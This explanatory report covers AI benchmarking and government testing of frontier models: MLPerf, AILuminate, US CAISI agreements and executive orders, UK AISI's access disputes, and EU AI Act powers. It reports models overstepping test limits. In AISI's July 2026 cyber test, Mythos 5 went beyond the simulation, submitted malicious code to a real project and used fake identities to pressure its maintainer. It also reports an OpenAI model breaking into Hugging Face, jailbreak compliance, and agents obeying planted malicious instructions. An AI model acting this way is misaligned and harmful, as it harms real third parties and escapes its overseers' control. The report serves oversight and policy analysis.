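The details on AMD and Google come from Kim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Google's cloud business did enter systems built on NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA listed 14 partners that had done the same, so more than half of the 24 organisations were testing one company's hardware, which shows that a test with many participants may cover few competing products.

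Because entrants choose their tests, nearly all of them can claim a best result in some category. Red Hat, for example, announced the best result on one model among systems using a particular NVIDIA chip, and on another model among systems using an older one. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* concluded that the three big chipmakers' results were only partly comparable.

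A missing result doesn't always mean that the system would have done badly. AMD entered the DeepSeek-R1 test in the next round in September and came top, according to *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. Perhaps AMD stayed out in April because its software wasn't ready. But entrants also choose the size of their system. AMD used 512 chips and NVIDIA's large system had 288, so AMD would have needed a lead of almost 80% to match NVIDIA chip for chip.

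Results also become outdated quickly. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* credits software improvements with making its systems up to 1.6 times as fast in September as in April. A buyer who relied on the April figure in September would have underestimated the product, whereas the usual worry about version drift is that buyers will overestimate it.

Coverage was patchy in training too. In June, 24 organisations submitted 95 results across seven tests, and only NVIDIA's platform appeared in all seven, according to 快科技's *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. That is about four results per organisation, but some entered more than one system for the same test, so the average organisation probably covered fewer than four tests.

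### AILuminate: grades for safety

MLCommons also runs AILuminate, which its *Better AI for Everyone* lists alongside the MLPerf tests. AILuminate gives a language model thousands of requests that invite harmful answers, and automated judges count how often the model complies. MLCommons keeps the official requests secret and offers developers a separate set for practice.

A trial version in April 2024 kept the models anonymous. The first full version, that December, named them and graded each on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. It rated versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 very good, OpenAI's GPT-4o good, and OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, poor. No model was rated excellent.

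These models were already public, so a tester did not need their developers' consent. Testing a public model also makes it harder for a developer to supply a special version, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. Because there are only five grades, a few lucky answers change a model's grade only if it is close to a boundary.

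## The United States: voluntary government testing of frontier models

AILuminate's testers could test models that were already public. The US government also wants to examine frontier models before release, when only the developer has a copy. No federal law requires the developer to share it, so officials rely on voluntary agreements. Most of the leading American developers have signed one, but the government publishes very little of what it finds.

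### Pledges, a reporting duty and the first agreements

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety pledges to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, made the same pledges that September. The companies promised internal and external testing before release, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), but the external tester did not have to be a government body.

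In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of major AI systems to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. The order used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that officials began to enforce the requirement in January 2024, before they had a common standard for the tests.

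Biden's order required developers to report test results but did not require them to submit their models. A duty to report results can discourage testing, but the 2023 pledges gave the companies that had made them a reason to keep testing. Outsiders never learned which effect was stronger, because the results went to officials and the duty lasted less than a year in practice. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

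In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, then a new part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out other frontier developers. The legal duty did not survive the change of president. The Trump administration did keep both voluntary agreements, with updated terms, and renamed the institute CAISI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

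### What CAISI receives and tests

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since August 2024. The announcement doesn't list the models or give a total for each company.

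Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. A model should refuse a customer who asks for help breaking into a bank's computers, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. That matters if someone later bypasses the safeguards or steals the model. Testers can measure this ability when the safeguards are removed. If a model is closed, meaning it stays on its developer's computers, they couldn't do this with an ordinary customer account. In this respect, a voluntary agreement gives CAISI better access than crash testers get by buying cars from a dealer.

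The drawback is that the result applies to a version no customer will use. A model could show strong hacking ability in CAISI's test and still be fairly safe to release if its safeguards hold. To judge that, CAISI also has to test the model with its safeguards on.

The tests focus on national security. Specialists from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, take part through a group called TRAINS. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Some of these specialists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company cannot easily find out, so a developer may learn something useful by submitting a model. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a newsletter article, reported that TRAINS had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use.

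Submitting a model also has drawbacks that crash tests and face recognition tests mostly lack. The Congressional Research Service warns that a government holding sensitive details of many companies' models becomes a target for attackers, and that participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data and their own test results.

### Who has signed

The group of companies with testing agreements differs slightly from the group that made other safety promises to the White House. The table includes the September 2026 accord, under which companies promised to police themselves.

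| Company | 2023 pledges | CAISI testing agreement, May 2026 | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | None announced | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | None announced | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | None announced | No |

Meta is the most notable absence. CAISI can download any open-weight model Meta publishes, but needs Meta's cooperation to examine a closed model before release. The May announcement also named no Chinese developer.

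Even for the five companies that have signed agreements, the published terms don't show whether they must submit every major model or may choose which to submit. A company can have an agreement and still hold back a particular model, much as some American health plans gave their scores to the accreditor one year but not the next.

### Chinese models, tested without consent

CAISI has published more about some models whose developers never agreed to testing. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its models with open weights, so CAISI can test them without the company's permission.

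In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which use a model to carry out tasks on a computer, by planting malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions.

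These differences are large enough that a business choosing a model for an agent should take them seriously. But part of the jailbreak gap may come from filters rather than the models themselves. Users of a closed American model usually can't avoid its developer's filters, while a downloaded model comes without any filters that its developer may run on its own service. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American models to win customers from Chinese ones, so others have good reason to repeat the tests. Anyone with the computing power can do so, because the models are public.

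CAISI has since tested Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the DeepSeek evaluation combined scores from nine widely used public benchmarks covering cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. Using public benchmarks makes the comparison easy to check, but it also makes it easier for a developer to train for the test.

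The public has seen few comparable reports on American models. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. CAISI's published work therefore shows DeepSeek's weaknesses much more clearly than OpenAI's or Google's. But CAISI has probably learned more from the unreleased models that American companies gave it, with their safeguards removed, than from models it could download.

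In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports. The directive came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior officials asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

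There are sensible reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of what a model can attack would help attackers, and a company might refuse to hand over a version of its model without safeguards if it expected the results to be published. But neither reason applies well to scores on public benchmarks, which outsiders could produce themselves.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. This part of the order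 does not mention CAISI, though it gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, a consulting role.

The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those other partners. This may be much earlier than the 30 days before public release that news reports often describe, because partners may receive a model long before the public does. Anthropic, for example, gave 150 organisations involved in cyber defence a preview of Claude Mythos, which turned out to be very good at finding software flaws, while delaying its general release. Under the order, the government would get access before such partners. Thirty days is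 a maximum, so the text would allow a developer to offer only three.

One clause provides that nothing in this section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It limits only what officials can do under this section, and another clause preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. Officials used one of those powers against Anthropic within two weeks.

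Some critics thought even the order's scheme was less voluntary than advertised. In a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote that a company "can decline the program" but not the label. Koopman is right about models already on sale, since the NSA could in principle test them as any customer could. Before a model's release, however, the NSA would ordinarily need the developer's help to run its benchmark.

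The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises another objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch an error. It proposes adding an assessment by federally funded research centres that take no money from AI developers, though officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would probably cause some delay, as with encryption modules.

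One advantage of a secret benchmark is that developers can't train a model to pass it. NIST gets much of that benefit in its face recognition tests by keeping the photographs secret while publishing its methods and scores.

### Was the abandoned draft mandatory?

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours before the ceremony. It would have given the government 90 days with each model. Accounts differ on whether companies would have had a choice. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory review with formal evaluation powers. LaCasse writes in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that the signed order "virtually mirrors" the draft except for the shorter period, and that submission was voluntary in both.

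LaCasse's account is more likely to be right. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the signed order's cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. If he had also defeated a compulsory review, he would surely have mentioned that first.

Sacks's argument makes sense for a voluntary scheme too. Three months is a long time to hold back a product while rivals release theirs, and a company free to refuse might well have refused. The shorter period makes it easier for companies to take part but gives testers less time to find problems. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme could miss a risk if the review is too short, the criteria are too narrow, or companies decline to join.

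### A framework that only participants can read

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August, an official told Axios. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials briefed a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The threshold is classified, but the order does not classify the framework itself. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," the official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

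The government planned to show the details of its testing framework only to participating companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

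Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither of the last two terms is clearly defined. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible instead of early versions, and that a mix of officials would run the review, with no single agency in charge.

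Asking for a nearly finished model reduces the difference between the version tested and the version released. But if testers find something serious in the last week before launch, the developer has little time to fix it and a strong reason to launch anyway. Testing an earlier version and then checking the final one would avoid this, but would mean more work for both sides.

The framework leaves out most of the Chinese models that Americans are likely to use. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, which several Chinese developers publish (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). A closed Chinese model might meet the reported definition, but its developer would have little reason to give it to an American intelligence agency. One source told Axios that the framework depends on companies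 wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Limits on the use of Chinese models were being negotiated separately.

The exemption still lets CAISI test an open-weight model, but only after its release, when anyone can download it, including people who want to misuse it. According to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to add open-weight models to the framework. If they do, American developers might submit such models before publishing them, but the change would do little about Chinese models.

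### Pressure from outside the framework

Anthropic had been giving models to government testers since 2024, but in June 2026 the government used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. According to the Chinese business news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and officials had to approve access case by case.

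In the same report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the American arrangement a system of "soft compliance". She argues that it is voluntary in name, but that a company cannot refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security. The June events support her argument for the few models that alarm officials most, but they don't show that a company with a less alarming model would suffer for declining a test.

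Government contracts could apply pressure more widely. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that in May the administration was considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. Testing would then be a conditional requirement, as it is for encryption modules. Even without such a rule, a company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon may think it unwise to turn down the NSA.

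### Auditors that the companies hire

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no law enforces it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

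The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

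Hiring an auditor is different from submitting a model to the government. The company chooses the auditor and will probably pay for the audit, as makers of encryption modules do with their testing laboratories. NIST checks those laboratories' work, but the December commitments include no government review of the auditor's work. They also don't require a company to send its model or the auditor's findings to CAISI or the NSA. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

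Auditors may still catch problems that a test shortly before launch would miss. In July an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic then disclosed three similar incidents with its own models. The models were undergoing tests at the time, according to 高. A review that begins 30 days before release comes too late for a model that causes harm during its developer's own tests. The companies have agreed to controls meant to stop models from reaching outside systems "in unexpected ways", the White House said in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether those controls work.

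### What participation proves when the results are secret

Five of the best-known American developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models. The theory of unravelling, in which sellers come forward because buyers treat silence as a bad sign, can't explain their participation. Customers don't see most of CAISI's results, so a developer can't win their business with a good result or lose it by staying silent. Participation on this scale is therefore not the very good news it would be if unravelling had caused it.

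In the running example, where quality ranges from 0 to 100, buyers still pay 50 for every product if all the scores stay secret. Secret testing can help them only if it changes the products. If officials privately persuade every seller below 20 to improve to 20 before release, the average quality rises from 50 to 52, and most of the benefit may go to people whom the worst products would have harmed. Such improvements could be well worth the effort when a product might help someone attack a hospital, but outsiders can't tell whether they happened. CAISI's agreements are meant to encourage voluntary improvements, but NIST's announcement gives no example of one.

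Companies have several reasons to take part that are unrelated to the quality of their models. They can get expert testing, stay on good terms with a large customer, and perhaps weaken the case for a law requiring testing. The May agreements appeared a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. The companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than a day, so the timing proves little, but they may have been considering the possibility of stricter rules for months. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, well before the export controls, which suggests that fear of this kind of intervention was not the original motive.

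It is also hard to know how voluntary the scheme is until a major developer openly refuses and keeps selling to the government, which none has done so far in the United States. But developers don't treat every government alike. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep new models from Britain's AISI.

A company's signature is weak evidence of how its latest model performed, or even of whether CAISI tested it. A release doesn't show that a model passed either, because the government has announced no pass mark and the order creates no power to stop a launch. Officials could publish the name and version of each model tested, the test dates, and whether the testers had a version without safeguards, which would fix part of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Customers still wouldn't know the scores,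 but they could see which models CAISI hadn't tested and ask the developers why.

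## The United Kingdom: a testing institute without a legal right of access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by 9 September news outlets were reporting that AISI had not tested it before release. AISI could not require Anthropic to submit the model, because no British law gives it a right of access. In the United States, the public cannot see which models CAISI has not tested.

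### From Bletchley to a bill that never came

AISI dates from the AI summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Several governments and leading developers agreed there to work together on testing new models before and after release. They did not define access, and a company that failed to provide it would face no penalty.

In April 2024, Politico reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not given AISI early access to their newest models, while Google DeepMind had given some. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Developers had also asked how long the tests would take. Despite these practical concerns, AISI and its American counterpart had tested a new model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release by the end of 2024.

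The Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate in 2025 to make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. No such law followed. In November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

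### What AISI does with a model

AISI tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. It receives about £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI relies on developers' goodwill to test closed models, and they credit its pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

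The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as capable at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI needs results from closed models to make this comparison, so when an American developer doesn't submit a model for testing, AISI also learns less about how far the Chinese models are behind.

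The public usually sees results only after release, even when AISI tested the model beforehand. The joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared four weeks after the launch, and the one on OpenAI's o1 13 days after. In its first published results, in May 2024, AISI identified five models only by colour. Other findings appear in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. The developer has the final say over what a system card includes.

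### One test in full

In July 2026, AISI gave several models a routine capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They then reviewed 122 runs of the challenge. In ten, a model had gone beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

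Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten out-of-bounds runs were by Mythos 5, which attempted 43 runs in total. Its rate was therefore 21%, but with so few runs, the true rate on this task could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. If the 43 runs were among the 122 that AISI reviewed, all the other models together went out of bounds once in 79 runs.

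In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI conceded that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour and has since improved its security and monitoring, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

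One possible excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this for AISI by rebuilding the test with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were not real, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

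A customer could not have run this test, because it needed a version without the usual safeguards. AISI published its first report on 4 August. Four weeks later Anthropic launched the successor, Mythos 5.1, and AISI could not check beforehand whether the new model did the same thing. American testers had the model, but the public doesn't know whether they ran a comparable test.

### September and October 2026

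*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes Anthropic's launch announcement as saying that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. These limits on customer access did not explain why AISI, a government tester, had to wait.

The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI while giving it to similar American bodies. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". British officials feared that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models, according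 to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). An unnamed senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

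An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, but AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute had lacked access to Anthropic's model.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to questions from Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

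Most of what is known about the request, its purpose and its withdrawal therefore comes from newspapers and unnamed officials. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico and Reuters described a request. Butcher also writes that this prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1, but nobody has published the date of the request, so it is unclear whether it came before the launch.

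Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. It lasted at least 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

### Which releases AISI tested

AISI doesn't appear to publish a complete list of the models it has tested, so the table below draws on several kinds of evidence. For 2025, it uses the developers' system cards, Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 and an August 2025 report in *Time* on Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Unknown" means no public statement seems to settle the matter.

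| Model | Released | Did AISI test it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | After release only | *Time* |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Unknown | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Before release | Anthropic's system card |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Unknown | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Before release | OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Before release | Anthropic's system card |
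| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Before release | Google's announcement |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 | 2026 | Yes, date unknown | AI Security Institute |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Before release, by implication, and again in July | Kelly; Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | By late July; earlier testing unknown | Bot Mutiny |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Not before release; later testing unknown | Jones |
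| OpenAI's Astra | 3 September 2026 | In the week of release; before or after unknown | Jones |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not before release | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not before release | Kelly |

A "yes" in this table can cover very different amounts of work. AISI's published contribution on GPT-5, for example, was mainly an attempt to break the safeguards against biological misuse. The evidence for the last two rows is weaker than for Mythos 5.1, because neither company confirmed to Kelly that it had held those models back.

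Information about testing is scarcest for Meta and xAI. AISI could have tested Llama 4 after release without telling anyone, because the model is open-weight, but it would have needed xAI's help to get access to Grok 4, a closed model, before release.

### What a refusal can mean

According to the theory of unravelling, observers should treat a developer's silence as bad news. Anyone who applied this rule to Mythos 5.1 would have concluded that Anthropic was hiding a dangerous model. That suspicion is understandable, because Mythos 5 had behaved much worse than the other models in the July test. But Anthropic submitted the new model to American testers, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to hide a bad result. In October it also published its own study of the July incident on the same day as AISI's.

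Deadline pressure is another possible reason. Mythos 5.1 came out less than three months after Mythos 5, and an extra round of tests takes staff time just before a launch. The companies made a similar complaint in 2024. This explanation fits September less well, because AISI tested Astra in the week of its release.

Confidentiality could matter more, since each additional tester is another place a model could leak from. AISI's security staff had just found data leaving one of their systems, which might make any developer hesitate, but nobody has produced evidence that the incident influenced Anthropic. OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as "critical", and AISI still tested it, so hacking ability alone doesn't explain who got access.

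Pressure from Washington is the best-supported explanation. After the government's interventions in June, both companies had strong reason to agree to a further request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol even though it objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". AISI then reportedly regained access when the White House changed its mind, with no reported change in the models or in AISI's tests.

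Pressure of this kind makes a refusal to submit a model much less informative. Suppose that 50 of 100 models would do badly in a test, and that developers refuse to submit 60% of the bad models and 20% of the good ones. They hold back 30 bad models and ten good ones, so a model that is held back has a 75% chance of being bad.

Now suppose a foreign government first blocks half the models, chosen without regard to quality, and the developers decide about the rest as before. AISI misses 40 bad models and 30 good ones, and the chance that a missing model is bad falls to 57%. If the government blocks every model, an observer learns nothing about a model's quality from a missing test. An observer who knew which models the government had blocked could set them aside and still draw the original conclusion about the others. It would therefore help if developers had to state why AISI had not tested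 a model, even if they remained free to refuse testing.

### Would a law have helped?

Ministers have not ruled out legislation, but they have not proposed a right of access. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published the day after the reported reversal, states that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, concerns the defences of essential services and the reporting of attacks on them.

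The committee's November report argued that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee early access, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham wants to pursue this through an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. For now the government is offering companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The Budget set aside £500 million for programmes that include frontier testing.

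On a Saturday in December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. Metreweli compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests and warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone, Business Quarter reported.

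Reynolds has a point about British leverage. A law that applied when a model went on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1 at launch, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. A broader law might have forced Anthropic to choose between a British demand and an American request. Legal power would be more useful against a company that didn't want to take part, as in 2024, or that wanted British customers before AISI had finished its tests. But the lack of a testing requirement did not protect British access either, since AISI still had to wait for Washington in September.

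## The European Union and China: evaluation required by law

Since 2 August 2026, European Union officials have had the legal power, which Britain lacks, to demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses. China requires a company to pass a government review before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. Neither system has a public body test every model for dangerous abilities. The EU leaves most of the testing to developers, and in the first months of enforcement it asked them for information rather than models. Chinese officials test publicly available services themselves, but mainly to check whether the answers contain forbidden content.

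### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Act defines these as models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". It imposes extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk", meaning their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security.

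The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, for instance because of its abilities or number of users.

A common rule of thumb shows what the threshold catches. If *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that are active at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, then

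training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Such a model is exempt from the extra duties unless the Commission designates it. The amount of computing is easy to define before anyone has tested a model, but it becomes a worse guide to ability as developers train more efficiently. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

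### The provider tests first

Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

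The provider runs these tests or arranges them, much as American carmakers measure the fuel economy of their own cars. Article 55 sets no pass mark, and a developer can release a model without official approval. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these duties if their model carries systemic risk. Developers of models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

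### When officials can demand a model

Under *Article 91* of the Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can start by demanding the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance.

Only Article 92 allows officials to test a model themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can test a model only if the information it got under Article 91 was insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can then demand access through a connection to the model or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

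This wording is broad, but it doesn't mention a version of the model without safeguards, which developers often give CAISI voluntarily. The AI Office could argue that it can't test for dangerous abilities without one, and a reluctant developer could argue that access to the product on sale is enough.

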